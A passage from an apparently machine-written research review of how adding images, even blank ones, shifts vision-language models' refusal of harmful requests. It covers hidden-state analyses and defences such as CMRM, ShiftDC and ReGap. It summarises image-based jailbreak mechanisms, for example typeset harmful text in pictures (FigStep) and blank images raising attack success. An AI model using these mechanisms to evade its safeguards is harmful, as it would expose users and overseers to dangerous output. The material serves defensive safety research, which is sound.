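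Zhang and colleagues also varied the size and number of white images in 17 of the settings. In the 15 that had shown a clear shift, no variation reversed its direction. Twelve allowed an image smaller than the standard one, and in 11 of those the smallest image produced at least 77 per cent of the shift that the standard image did. For Qwen3-VL-2B, 194 image tokens had about as much effect as 3,074.

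Measurements of a model's hidden states also fit this. In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) measured the image-induced shift, which is the change in a model's hidden state when an image is added to the text. In a middle layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, harmless images and jailbreak images moved the hidden state in nearly the same average direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.95.

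An image also makes the input longer, and the added length alone could affect refusals. To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the image with neutral text of the same number of tokens. The text did not reproduce the image's effect in 11 of the 15 settings where the image caused a clear shift. It had far less effect in nine of them and the opposite effect in two. One of those two was GLM-4.6V-Flash with reasoning, which shifted by −0.56 with the image and +0.41 with the text.

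In the other four settings (Gemma-3-12B, both modes of InternVL3.5-8B, and MiMo-VL without reasoning), the matched filler moved the threshold about as far as the blank image did, or further. These shifts may come from the added length, so they are not good evidence of an effect specific to images. Qwen3-VL-32B and Muse-Glimmer-30B were not tested with matched filler, but an unmatched filler passage moved the threshold further than the blank image did in both models.

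Blank images and photographs have similar effects when the photographs are unrelated to the request. In Li and colleagues' tests of LLaVA-1.5, harmful pictures that matched the requests had more effect than blank ones, so an image's content can add to the effect of including an image at all.

### Two versions of LLaVA

Zong and colleagues built both of the study's LLaVA-1.5-7B models from Vicuna-7B. They trained one, Clean, without the flagged harmful examples. They trained the other, Mixed, on the original data plus VLGuard, which made up about 0.3 per cent of the total in the second training stage. Around two thirds of VLGuard's examples teach the model to refuse, and all of them come with an image.

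| Version and input | Harmless refused (%) | Harmful refused (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, text only | 20.9 | 61.8 | 1.11 | 0.25 |
| Clean, blank image | 4.8 | 29.3 | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| Mixed, text only | 56.8 | 87.2 | 0.96 | −0.65 |
| Mixed, blank image | 71.9 | 95.4 | 1.10 | −1.13 |

The same white image, at the same place in the input, made Clean refuse much less often and Mixed refuse more often. Both models started from the same backbone but differed in their fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning can determine whether an image makes a model refuse more or less often.

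The direction of the results fits this reading. LLaVA's usual training examples could teach a model to answer whenever an image is present, and VLGuard's refusals teach it to link images with refusing. A white image would then cue whichever response the model had learned to give alongside images. The harmful examples that Zong and colleagues removed from Clean can't account for the contrast, because Mixed was still trained on them and they should make a model looser. In Li and colleagues' tests, a blank image also made the original LLaVA-1.5-7B looser, though its training data had neither the removals nor VLGuard.

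In the four-cell comparison, adding the image raises the rate at which Clean answers harmful requests by 32.5 points and lowers Mixed's rate by 8.2 points, so the effect of the image depends on training.

In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in newer models. They fine-tuned two finished VLMs on VLGuard, then gave them safe instructions with and without a white image. Adding the image raised the refusal rate from 17.6 to 42.2 per cent in Qwen2-VL-7B and from 38.0 to 48.7 per cent in InternVL2.5-8B. Both models refused more often with the white image than with photographs that belonged to the instructions.

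Ding and colleagues did not run this test on the models before VLGuard training, so we can't tell from their results alone whether VLGuard caused the effect. Xia and colleagues provide a rough baseline for Qwen2-VL-7B without VLGuard training. A white image lowered its refusals of harmless OR-Bench requests from 80.1 to 69.5 per cent but raised its refusals of XSTest's safe questions by 3 points. The instructions differ between the studies, but the pattern is close to that of Clean and Mixed.

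The LLaVA comparison still uses only one trained model of each kind. It also can't show which part of the model learned to link images with refusals, because LLaVA's second training stage updates the projector and the language model together. Mixed's projector may produce different image vectors than Clean's, or its language model may respond differently to similar vectors. Swapping the two projectors and repeating the test would help distinguish these explanations.

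Researchers could test the proposed link directly by training two more versions of LLaVA on the same refusals of openly harmful requests, one with images and one with text alone. If the link explains the results, adding a white image should make the version trained with images refuse more often and the text-only version refuse less often.

The contrast is also not evidence that Clean forgot how to refuse. Clean still refused most of the harmful requests without an image, and adding one did not change d′. Zhang and colleagues did not test Vicuna on these requests, so their figures don't show how much fine-tuning had already reduced LLaVA's refusals of text-only requests.

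### Where in the model the image acts

The model processes tokens from left to right, so an image placed after the request can't change the hidden states at the request's tokens. Zhang and colleagues put the image after the request in 19 settings, and the threshold still moved clearly in 14 of them. In those 14, the image must have acted through the positions that follow the request: the image tokens, the markers that end the user's turn and open the answer, and the answer itself.

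A second test blocked all positions after the image from using information from the image tokens, in every layer. The image stayed in the input, so the input length did not change. The table gives refusal rates in per cent. The text-only and blank-image figures differ slightly from the earlier ones because most of these tests used fewer requests.

| Model and requests | Text only | Blank image | Blank image, blocked |
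|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL, harmless | 42.6 | 19.9 | 52.7 |
| MiMo-VL, harmful | 93.9 | 67.9 | 96.0 |
| LLaVA Clean, harmless | 20.0 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| LLaVA Clean, harmful | 61.1 | 29.2 | 55.0 |
| LLaVA Mixed, harmless | 54.3 | 67.8 | 62.5 |
| LLaVA Mixed, harmful | 87.0 | 95.6 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, harmless | 46 | 82 | 55 |
| Kimi-VL, harmless | 10 | 26 | 17 |

Blocking moved refusals back towards the text-only level in every row, though the change in Kimi-VL could be due to chance. In LLaVA Clean, it restored about four fifths of the lost refusals of harmful requests but less than a third of the lost refusals of harmless ones, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain the remainder. In both LLaVA versions, the image comes before the request, so the block also affects how the model processes the request. The block also has side effects, since it left MiMo-VL's refusal rate for harmless requests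 ten points higher than with text alone. The image's content can't have caused this increase, because no later position had access to it.

Zhang and colleagues then took the hidden state at the last input position, just before the answer begins, and measured how far it lay along the refusal direction, which separates requests a model refuses from those it answers. They used text-only requests to estimate how this value relates to refusals, then used that relationship to predict how the image would change refusals of harmless requests. The prediction accounted for 56 per cent of the change in Qwen3-VL-8B and 81 per cent in LLaVA Clean. In MiMo-VL, the predicted change had the right sign but was about twice as large as the actual change.

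In Kimi-VL and LLaVA Mixed, adding the image hardly changed the value along this direction, although refusals rose by 19 and 15 points. The image may therefore reduce refusals in Clean and increase them in Mixed through different mechanisms. The refusal direction that Zhang and colleagues measured could also be too narrow to capture what VLGuard training added.

Their last test changed the hidden state directly. In layer 18 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 36 layers, they calculated the average image-induced shift at the last input position. They added it to text-only requests and subtracted it from requests with the blank image, using an intervention that Yin and colleagues had developed to compare defences. Of 100 harmless requests, the model refused:

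- 44 as text alone, 65 with the shift added, and 39 with a random change of the same size
- 81 with the blank image, 64 with the shift removed, and 79 with a random change removed

Changing one position in one layer therefore reproduced or removed about half of the image's effect, while random changes had no such effect. This is stronger evidence than the measurements along the refusal direction, because Zhang and colleagues altered the suspected cause. But they tested only one model, which becomes stricter with an image. They also used only harmless requests, because the model refused 97 of 100 harmful ones with or without the image. The test therefore doesn't directly show how a blank image makes LLaVA Clean or MiMo-VL answer harmful requests.

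### Do images as such weaken refusals?

Images do not always weaken refusals, and a few clear cases of stricter refusal are enough to show this. Li and colleagues call image input the alignment vulnerability of VLMs, and Guo and colleagues blame the inclusion of visual inputs, but neither claim holds for all images. With a white image or an everyday photograph, the models Zhang and colleagues tested refused more often in ten settings and less often in seven. We can't infer much about VLMs overall from this split, because several settings are versions of the same model.

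The claim that a blank image makes models refuse less often came largely from tests of LLaVA-1.5 and similar models on harmful requests, and it is correct for LLaVA-1.5. In that model, a blank image alone produced about two thirds of the rise in attack success that Li and colleagues measured with harmful pictures, so much of the apparent effect of a picture's content comes from including any image at all. Studies of image jailbreaks therefore need to test a blank image before crediting an attack's success to what its picture shows.

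It could still be true that images weaken refusals unless a model has learned to refuse when an image is present. LLaVA Clean and Mixed both fit this narrower claim, as does MiniGPT-4, which answered more harmful requests with a blank image even though its language model was frozen. Testing the claim on the other models would require knowing which refusals their developers trained with images, which Zhang and colleagues did not examine.

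## How does an image change the model's internal state?

Adding an image shifts a VLM's hidden states, and in LLaVA and several other models, undoing part of that shift brings back many refusals. These models can evidently still refuse, but the image makes them less likely to. Almost all of the experiments start from a VLM that has already been fine-tuned, so they don't show whether vision-language fine-tuning made the models susceptible to this effect.

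### Leaving the region of text

A language model's safety training uses text, so it covers only the kinds of hidden states that text produces. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* proposes that an image shifts the model into hidden states where it never learned to refuse. Developers train the image encoder and the backbone separately, so image and word vectors tend to lie far apart, and the projector only partly merges them.

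To measure the effect, researchers compare the hidden states for the same request with and without the image:

Δh(x, image) = h(x, image) − h(x)

Here x is the text of the request, h is the hidden state at one layer, usually at the last input position, and Δh is the change in h that the image causes.

The paper's first evidence is a set of plots made with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. The plots cover LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and ShareGPT4V, a VLM with LLaVA's design but different training data. In all three models, inputs with an image formed a separate group from inputs without one, whether the image was a photograph, a noisy photograph or a blank square.

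Any working VLM would show this separation, since a model can't answer questions about a picture unless the picture changes its hidden states. The plots don't show that the change affects refusals.

A blank image made models refuse more often in ten of the settings that Zhang and colleagues tested. This also counts against the idea that refusals work only when the hidden state is in the region that text inputs occupy, because every image should then weaken them. The direction in which an image shifts the hidden state must matter, not just whether the state leaves that region.

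### Subtracting the shift

The same paper introduces CMRM (Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation), which changes the hidden states while the model runs. Its developers assume that the hidden state for a request with an image is the sum of an ideal state h*, which contains the useful visual information, and a harmful shift that any image would cause:

h(x, image) = h*(x, image) + α · [h(x, blank) − h(x)]

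"Blank" stands for an image without meaningful content, and α sets the strength of the shift. Solving for h* with α = 1 gives

h*(x, image) = h(x) + [h(x, image) − h(x, blank)]

The corrected state is therefore the text-only state plus whatever distinguishes this picture from a meaningless one. CMRM computes it in three steps:

1. It runs the model on the request alone and on the request with a meaningless image, and records the last position's hidden state in every layer.
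2. It estimates the shift. The sample-level version uses the difference for that particular request. The dataset-level version uses PCA to extract one direction per layer from the differences for many requests.
3. It runs the model on the real input and corrects the last position's hidden state in every layer.

One published formula adds the difference h(x) − h(x, blank) and another subtracts it, although only adding it moves the state towards text. PCA is an odd choice for the dataset-level version because it normally subtracts the average first, so its leading direction describes how the shifts vary between requests rather than the shift they share.

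The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses to VLSafe's malicious questions, as judged by Llama-3.1-8B.

| Input and correction | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 1.91 | 0.68 | 4.13 |
| Question and caption | 5.52 | 1.25 | 5.32 |
| Question and photograph | 61.53 | 31.80 | 57.09 |
| Photograph, dataset-level CMRM | 5.41 | 4.95 | 1.91 |
| Photograph, sample-level CMRM | 3.15 | 0.79 | 1.46 |

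Describing the photograph in words raised LLaVA-7B's rate by less than 4 points, while the photograph itself raised it by 60. The information in the photograph therefore explains little of the rise. Correcting the hidden states removed nearly all of the rise.

Since even the text-only figures come from the VLM's fine-tuned weights, LLaVA-7B's results fill only the bottom row of the four-cell comparison:

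| Unsafe responses on VLSafe | Text only | With the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights (Vicuna) | Not measured | Not measured |
| Fine-tuned weights (LLaVA) | 1.91% | 61.53% |

Even so, the bottom row limits the size of the fine-tuning effect. Vicuna's rate of unsafe responses can't be below zero, so fine-tuning added at most 1.9 points on text, while the image added 59.6. The limit is much looser on the paper's other test, which uses 330 jailbreak prompts collected mainly from websites and online forums. LLaVA-7B gave unsafe responses to 12.7 per cent of these prompts as text and 21.5 per cent with a photograph, so fine-tuning could have added up to 12.7 points, while the image added 8.8.

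The missing result in the top-right cell matters more, because without it we can't tell how much of the 59.6-point image effect on VLSafe depends on fine-tuning.

### How much CMRM restores

In some tests, CMRM made the VLM safer than it was on text alone. ShareGPT4V's rate on VLSafe fell to 1.5 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent for the questions without images, and LLaVA-7B's rate on the jailbreak prompts fell to 4.6 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent. If CMRM only undid the effect of the image, the rates should not fall below the text-only level, so it probably does something else as well.

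The corrections may make the model less able to answer at all. When asked how to hurt people with skis, LLaVA-7B with the sample-level correction replied, "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what you mean." The judge counts such a reply as safe. With the dataset-level correction at double strength, the model said only, in vague terms, that it was unsure.

At normal strength, CMRM did little damage to ordinary abilities. The sample-level version lowered LLaVA-7B's score on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, from 68.0 to 66.1 per cent. But CMRM was not tested on harmless requests that sound dangerous, so it may also have increased over-refusal.

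The method's effect also depends on which layers it corrects. With the dataset-level version, 4.3 per cent of LLaVA-7B's responses were unsafe when the method corrected all 32 layers, and 16.9 per cent were unsafe when it corrected only layers 5 to 24. ShareGPT4V's rate rose less, from 1.9 to 3.5 per cent.

Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) reran CMRM in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, and it performed much worse. They used the LoRA version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a different judge and seven tests. CMRM lowered the average unsafe rate only from 50.4 to 45.2 per cent. The unsafe rate fell from 68.3 to 53.1 per cent on Li and colleagues' 750 harmful instructions with matching photographs, but rose from 59.0 to 62.8 per cent on FigStep.

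The FigStep result makes sense given how CMRM works. CMRM moves the hidden state towards the one for the text alone. In FigStep, the harmful content is in the image, and the text is just a harmless request to fill in a list, which wouldn't lead the model to refuse.

### Removing only the part that looks safe

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, avoid this problem by replacing the image with a caption instead of leaving it out. Their method, ShiftDC, also removes only part of the shift, to keep more of the visual information:

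1. The VLM writes a caption of the image, guided by the request.
2. ShiftDC computes the shift between the two versions, m = h(x, image) − h(x, caption).
3. It uses a safety direction s, the average hidden state for safe texts minus the average for unsafe texts. The researchers compute this in advance.
4. It finds the part of m that lies along s, which is (m · s / |s|²) · s, and subtracts it from h(x, image).

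An invented example with two dimensions shows the effect. Let s = (1, 0), so that a larger first number means "looks safer". The hidden state is (−3, 1) for the request with a caption and (1, 4) with the image. The shift is (4, 3), and its part along s is (4, 0). Subtracting that part from the image's hidden state gives the corrected state, (−3, 4). The correction returns the first number to its value for the caption and leaves the second unchanged.

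In general, the dot product of the corrected state with s is h(x, image) · s − m · s = h(x, caption) · s. ShiftDC therefore gives the image the same position on the safety direction as its caption at each layer it corrects.

The results suggest that the caption accounts for most of the change in attack success rate (ASR). Zou and colleagues tested the models on MM-SafetyBench, where pictures convey the harm, and scored the responses by keywords. The table gives the ASR in per cent for generated pictures with typeset words.

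| Model | Harmful question as text | Image | Caption instead of image | Image with ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.2 | 70.5 | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 35.2 | 58.4 | 36.3 | 34.6 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 52.7 | 72.4 | 53.6 | 44.6 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 46.6 | 69.7 | 47.7 | 46.2 |

Replacing the image with a caption achieved between two thirds and nine tenths of ShiftDC's improvement, or slightly more. ShiftDC's advantage is that the model still receives the image. With ShiftDC, LLaVA-7B scored 30.4 on MM-Vet, a test of visual abilities, compared with 30.5 without it and 25.4 with captions alone.

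These averages understate the effect on clearly harmful requests. Five of the 13 categories cover topics such as legal or financial advice, where the models almost always answer even without an image. In the illegal activity category, LLaVA-7B's ASR fell from 78.3 to 7.2 per cent.

Unlike CMRM, ShiftDC worked worst when it corrected all layers and best when it started in the middle ones. Zou and colleagues suggest that early layers do not yet represent safety as a clear direction. The two methods remove different things, so their best layers don't reveal a single place where images affect refusals.

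### Does the shift point towards "safe"?

Zou and colleagues argue that adding an image to a harmful request moves the model's hidden state towards those of safe requests. They trained a linear classifier, which separates two groups with a flat boundary, to distinguish safe texts from unsafe ones by their hidden states. In the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, it classified about 90 per cent of new texts correctly. On inputs with images, accuracy fell to around 60 per cent because the classifier labelled about 70 per cent of the unsafe requests as safe. It labelled about 95 per cent of the safe requests correctly.

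However, the unsafe examples come from MM-SafetyBench, while the safe ones come from LLaVA's own fine-tuning data. The classifier and the safety direction may therefore partly capture differences in style or subject, or whether LLaVA was trained on the examples.

Zou and colleagues also compared the direction of the image-induced shift with the safety direction. The cosine similarity was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. A blank image also produced a positive value.

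This result would fit with the move towards "safe" causing the harmful answers. But hidden states also differ depending on whether the model is about to answer or refuse, so sorting the requests by outcome could produce the same result whatever led the model to answer. ShiftDC provides better evidence because it changes the hidden state and then measures the outcome. However, it relies on a caption that also adds a description of the harm in words.

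### The gap between image and text tokens

The image-induced shift describes what happens to the hidden state at one position, usually the last. Yang and colleagues study a related quantity, the modality gap, which is the distance between the regions that image tokens and text tokens occupy. They measure it with the Modality Integration Rate (MIR), which adds up the distances over all layers k and takes the logarithm:

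MIR = log Σ FID(image tokens at layer k, text tokens at layer k)

FID = |μ(image) − μ(text)|² + Tr(C(image) + C(text) − 2 · √(C(image) · C(text)))

μ is the average vector of a group and C is its covariance matrix, which describes how the vectors spread around the average. Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The first term is large when the groups have different centres, and the second when they have different shapes.

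Yang and colleagues compared several versions of LLaVA, ShareGPT4V and MiniGPT-4. Finished VLMs with a larger gap gave more unsafe responses (correlation 0.71). The gap after the first training stage, which they call pretraining, correlated with both the finished model's unsafe response rate (0.78) and its gap (0.93).

That first stage trains only the projector, so changes to the backbone's weights can't have created the gap, though they can still alter it. According to the paper's appendix, LLaVA-7B's MIR was 3.35 after the first stage. It then fell to 3.09 with full fine-tuning, or rose to 3.81 with LoRA instead.

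The correlation with unsafe responses is weak evidence that the gap causes them, partly because the appendix lists only six checkpoints. Two pairs each share a first stage, which leaves four different values for the early gap, and one of these appears to belong to a model that Yang and colleagues had trained to have a small gap. If these six checkpoints are the points behind the correlation of 0.78, it would not be significant at the usual 5 per cent level even if they were all independent, because six points require a correlation of about 0.81.

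The models also differ in ways that could affect both the gap and safety. LLaVA-13B has a smaller gap than LLaVA-7B, but its backbone, Vicuna-13B, also refused more harmful text than Vicuna-7B in Zong and colleagues' tests. That difference could make the larger VLM safer regardless of its gap. ShareGPT4V differs from LLaVA in its training data, and MiniGPT-4 differs from LLaVA in both its training data and its projector.

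### Shrinking the gap during training

Yang and colleagues also ran a more informative experiment, in which they changed the gap and kept the rest of the training the same. Their method, ReGap, adds a second term to the first stage's objective:

L = L(caption) + λ · average of |v − t|²

L(caption) is the usual loss for predicting an image's caption. The average is over all pairs of an image token v and a text token t at the language model's input, and λ gives the two terms a similar weight. The projector therefore learns to produce vectors that are useful for predicting captions and close to word vectors.

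The gap shrank considerably. The appendix gives an MIR of 1.85 for what appears to be the finished ReGap model, compared with 3.81 for the ordinary LoRA version of LLaVA-7B. Since MIR is a logarithm, this is a several-fold reduction. The unsafe rate fell by much less:

| Unsafe responses by LLaVA-7B (LoRA), per cent | Vicuna, text only | LLaVA | LLaVA with ReGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' instructions, matching photographs | 26.1 | 68.3 | 52.0 |
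| MM-SafetyBench, pictures with typeset words | 2.6 | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| FigStep | 0.5 | 59.0 | 58.8 |
| Average of seven tests | 12.4 | 50.4 | 44.8 |

When the text stated the harm, ReGap removed about two fifths of the difference in unsafe responses between Vicuna on text and LLaVA with photographs. It made almost no difference when typeset images conveyed the harm. So the modality gap seems to contribute to harmful answers when the request is explicit, but it can't be the main cause in all these tests, because most of the unsafe responses remained after the gap shrank.

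Reducing the gap at other points in the model or in training helped less. The rate with matching photographs was 63.2 per cent when Yang and colleagues applied the extra term to the first three layers, and 67 per cent when they applied it during the second training stage.

### An audit of five models

Most tests of CMRM and ShiftDC used LLaVA or similar models, and neither paper compared its correction with an arbitrary change of the same size. The comparison matters because any large disturbance might stop a model from answering. Yin and colleagues made this comparison and tested three layers in each of five VLMs.

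They first averaged the shifts that harmless images caused and scaled the result to length 1, which gives a direction u. Then, at a single layer, they replaced the hidden state with

h(x, image) − |Δh(x)| · u

where |Δh(x)| is the length of the shift that a harmless image causes for the same request. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of equal length. They estimated u on half of the requests and used the other half for testing.

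The requests came from four collections of jailbreaks, and Yin and colleagues kept only those that the model refused as text. For layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, this left 63 test requests, of which the model refused:

- 100 per cent as text alone, because of how they were selected
- 15.9 per cent with the jailbreak image
- 61.9 per cent with the image and the average shift subtracted
- 15.9 per cent with the image and a random vector subtracted

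Subtracting the average shift restored 29 of the 53 lost refusals, while subtracting a random vector produced no net gain in refusals. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the change, not only its size. The drop from 100 to 15.9 per cent overstates how much images weaken refusals in general, because the selection excluded every request for which an image could have made the model stricter.

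The next table gives the gain in refusals, in percentage points, from subtracting the average shift at an early, a middle and a late layer.

| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6 | 46 | 69 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6 | 28 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12 | 23 | 62 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 6 | 52 | 79 |
| Pixtral-12B | 29 | 69 | 70 |

With random vectors, the changes ranged from −8 to +3 points. The average shift clearly did better in 13 of the 15 cases, or 11 after correcting for the number of comparisons. Late hidden states are closer to the output, so changing them affects the first words of the answer more directly. The larger gains in late layers therefore don't mean that the image causes the harm there.

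### How large is the effect?

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In a second run on layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, subtracting the average shift raised the refusal rate to only 34.9 per cent. Yin and colleagues attribute the lower figure to testing on requests they had also used to estimate the shift, although that should make the method look better. In a third run, on 40 requests, the model refused 32.5 per cent at normal strength and 72.5 per cent at double strength.

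The scoring method matters even more. Yin and colleagues looked for refusal phrases at the start of the answer. When they used Llama-3.1-8B as a judge instead, the average gain across the 15 cases fell from 41 to 8 points. Before any correction, the judge classified 81 to 95 per cent of the responses with images as refusals, while the keyword search classified 11 to 32 per cent as refusals. The two methods agreed on only 43 per cent of the labels.

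According to the judge, images had removed few refusals in the first place, and many responses that keyword matching counted as jailbreaks were evasive or indirect refusals. Without labels from human readers, we can't say which method is more accurate. But the average shift beat the random vector in 13 of the 15 cases under both methods.

### One direction for harmless and jailbreak images

Harmless and jailbreak images moved the hidden state in similar directions in all 15 cases, with cosine similarities between 0.75 and 0.99. Most of the average shift therefore comes from simply adding an image, which fits the strong effects of blank images on LLaVA.

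Yin and colleagues conclude that jailbreak images differ from harmless ones mainly in how far they push along this common direction, but their measurements only partly support this. A classifier that used only position along the common direction scored a jailbreak image higher than a harmless one 66 per cent of the time on average, where chance is 50 per cent. Classifiers that used the whole hidden state did so about 99 per cent of the time, even after the researchers had removed the common direction. Most of the information that separates the two kinds of image must therefore lie outside that direction, and Wei and colleagues isolate a separate shift related to successful jailbreaks.

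The average shift also overlaps with the refusal direction, which researchers usually compute from text as the difference between the average hidden states for refused and answered requests. The cosine similarity between the two was positive in every case and averaged 0.35, which Yin and colleagues interpret as a common movement from refusing towards complying. A cosine of 0.35 means about an eighth of the shift's squared length lies along the refusal direction. The rest could represent the picture's content, its format or aspects of refusal that a single direction misses.

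Yin and colleagues swapped the average shifts of LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B, which was possible because the two models' hidden states are the same size. Each model's shift restored almost no refusals in the other, and the two shifts were nearly perpendicular. This would be expected even if images affected both models in the same way, because separately trained networks need not use the same coordinates for the same thing. The result shows that developers need to estimate the shift separately for each model family, but not that the mechanism differs between families.

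Other changes restored refusals about as well as subtracting the average shift, which added 22 points on average in one set of runs. In those runs, subtracting the difference between the jailbreak and harmless shifts added 26 points, and using the text-based refusal direction added 17. An emphatic instruction to ignore the image added 27 points, mostly in the Qwen models and Pixtral. The audit labels two of these directions "CMRM-like" and "ShiftDC-like", but CMRM subtracts an image-induced shift, so these figures don't show which of the two published methods works better.

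### Did training create the sensitivity?

The corrections to hidden states leave the model's weights unchanged. If fine-tuning had completely erased a model's ability to refuse, removing the image's effect would not bring the refusals back. The CMRM and audit results are therefore good evidence that the tested VLMs retain at least part of this ability, and that the image-induced shift helps to suppress it.

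Subtracting the image-induced shift might push the model towards refusing everything, even if the image did not cause the problem through that shift, because the shift overlaps with the refusal direction. Researchers can make a model refuse by adding a refusal direction r to its hidden state, h + α · r, or stop it from refusing by removing the part along r, h − (h · r) · r. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) uses such interventions to test whether a direction is relevant to refusals, "rather than to establish causal mediation".

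Two further tests would help to settle this. The first is to subtract the shift from harmless requests with images and check whether the model still answers them. Yin and colleagues checked only that it could still answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. The second is to add the shift to text-only requests and see whether the model stops refusing harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on harmless requests, but in a model that images make stricter.

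Even a complete set of such tests would not show where the sensitivity comes from. Two VLMs could both refuse harmful text requests but answer them when a photograph is attached. In the first, the backbone is frozen, and image vectors push its hidden states into a region that safety training never covered. In the second, fine-tuning has taught the model to answer whenever it receives an image. In both models, the image shifts the hidden states towards answering, and subtracting that shift would restore refusals, but only the second model's weakness comes from changes to the backbone.

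To separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of image inputs, researchers would have to measure how images shift the hidden state before and after the backbone is fine-tuned. In LLaVA, they could measure how far a set of photographs moves the hidden state along Vicuna's refusal direction after the first training stage, then repeat the measurement with the same photographs after the second stage, which fine-tunes the backbone. If most of the movement appeared only after the second stage, fine-tuning the backbone would be the main source of the model's sensitivity to images.

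MiniGPT-4 offers some indirect evidence because its language model is frozen. Zou and colleagues found that their classifier separated safe from unsafe requests much less well with images in this model too, so this effect does not require fine-tuning the language model. But training the projector can also have an effect. When Yang and colleagues added ReGap to the first stage of MiniGPT-4's training, the model's average unsafe rate on Li and colleagues' instructions, paired with three kinds of images, fell from 54.4 to 30.1 per cent. They had only part of the original training data, and the resulting models could not follow the instructions in two other tests, so the size of the drop may not be the same in a fully trained MiniGPT-4.

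## Does the model miss the harm, or see it and answer anyway?

VLMs probably do both, depending on where the harm is. When the text states a harmful aim, they seem to detect it and often answer anyway, though the evidence for this is weaker than the papers suggest. When only the picture shows the danger, a VLM can often identify it if asked, but doesn't use that information when judging whether the request is safe. Neither finding rules out fine-tuning as a cause.

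### Three steps to a refusal

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to take in the content, classify it as harmful, and act on that classification. Suppose a picture contains the words "install hidden cameras" and the text asks for instructions. The model could misread the picture, read the words correctly but treat the task as an ordinary household job, or represent the request as harmful in its hidden states and still write the instructions.

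Zou and colleagues, who developed ShiftDC, think images disrupt the model's safety classification, so it classifies harmful requests as safe. Besides testing classifiers trained on text, they trained and tested linear classifiers directly on inputs with images. These correctly classified inputs as safe or unsafe about 65 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for text. Wei and colleagues argue instead that the model detects the harm but fails to refuse.

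Even without an image, a language model may recognize harm and still not refuse. *HARC* (2026) finds one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The two directions are closely linked in the middle layers and diverge most in the late ones. An input could therefore activate the harmfulness direction without activating the refusal direction, and *HARC* suggests that some jailbreaks work this way.

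Refusal rates give some indication of whether an image hides the harm from the model or changes how readily it refuses. If an image hid the harm, d′, which measures how well the model separates harmful from harmless requests, should fall. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a blank image moved the refusal threshold much more often than it lowered d′. A blank image therefore probably doesn't work mainly by hiding the harm, although a picture with content could do more to hide it.

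Their tests with the image after the request don't show whether the model misses the harm or detects it and answers anyway. The image left the hidden states at the request's tokens unchanged, but the model may still be computing whether the request is harmful at later positions, which the image does affect.

### Keeping the harm in the text

Wei and colleagues object to how other researchers tested the missed-harm view. A typical test takes a request such as "Demonstrate how to hack into personal devices", changes it to "Demonstrate how to perform this activity", and adds a picture of hacking. Because the test changes the wording as well as adding an image, the new wording could be responsible for the harmful answer. The picture may also fail to convey the request, since fraud or a privacy violation is harder to show than a bomb.

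The objection applies to Zou and colleagues' data, but less clearly to Guo and colleagues' feature plots, which used harmful instructions paired with safe images.

Wei and colleagues therefore kept the harmful aim in the text and added pictures, and the images still mattered. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Wei and colleagues cite a rise of 28.13 percentage points when a blank image accompanies the harmful instructions in HADES, a set from Li and colleagues. Rewording can't explain this rise.

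For their own analysis, they used 7,290 harmful inputs from HADES and MM-SafetyBench and 3,000 harmless ones from LLaVA's training data. They examined the hidden state at the last input position in LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B, and report three observations:

- **Separate groups.** In plots made with principal component analysis, harmless, refused and jailbroken inputs form different groups. The first component separates harmless from harmful inputs, and the second separates refused from jailbroken ones.
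- **Accurate classifiers.** Linear classifiers sort inputs into the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers. This confirms that the separation also exists in the full hidden states, not only in the plots.
- **Warnings in harmful answers.** Many jailbroken answers include a remark about risk, law or ethics.

Jailbroken inputs don't lie among the harmless inputs, where we would expect them if the model had mistaken harmful requests for harmless ones. This is the main argument for the failed-refusal view, which holds that the model recognizes the harm but answers anyway.

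However, the harmless inputs also come from a different source, pairing photographs with ordinary questions, while the harmful inputs use generated pictures or typeset words. A classifier could separate them by subject or style without using any information about harm. Source alone probably doesn't explain Wei and colleagues' near-perfect results, because Zou and colleagues' safe and unsafe inputs also came from different sources, and their classifiers still did poorly with images. The more likely reason is that the text contained the harmful wording. But a model can represent the topic of hacking without classifying the request as something to refuse.

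The difference between refused and jailbroken inputs has a similar problem, because some jailbroken inputs may be milder than the refused ones, such as MM-SafetyBench's requests for legal and financial advice.

A better comparison would use harmful and harmless requests with similar wording and the same picture. Guo and colleagues' data came closer to this, but they averaged over image and text positions, which obscured the difference between the requests. Using Wei and colleagues' last-position measurement on matched requests would avoid both the mismatch and the averaging.

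### What the warnings show

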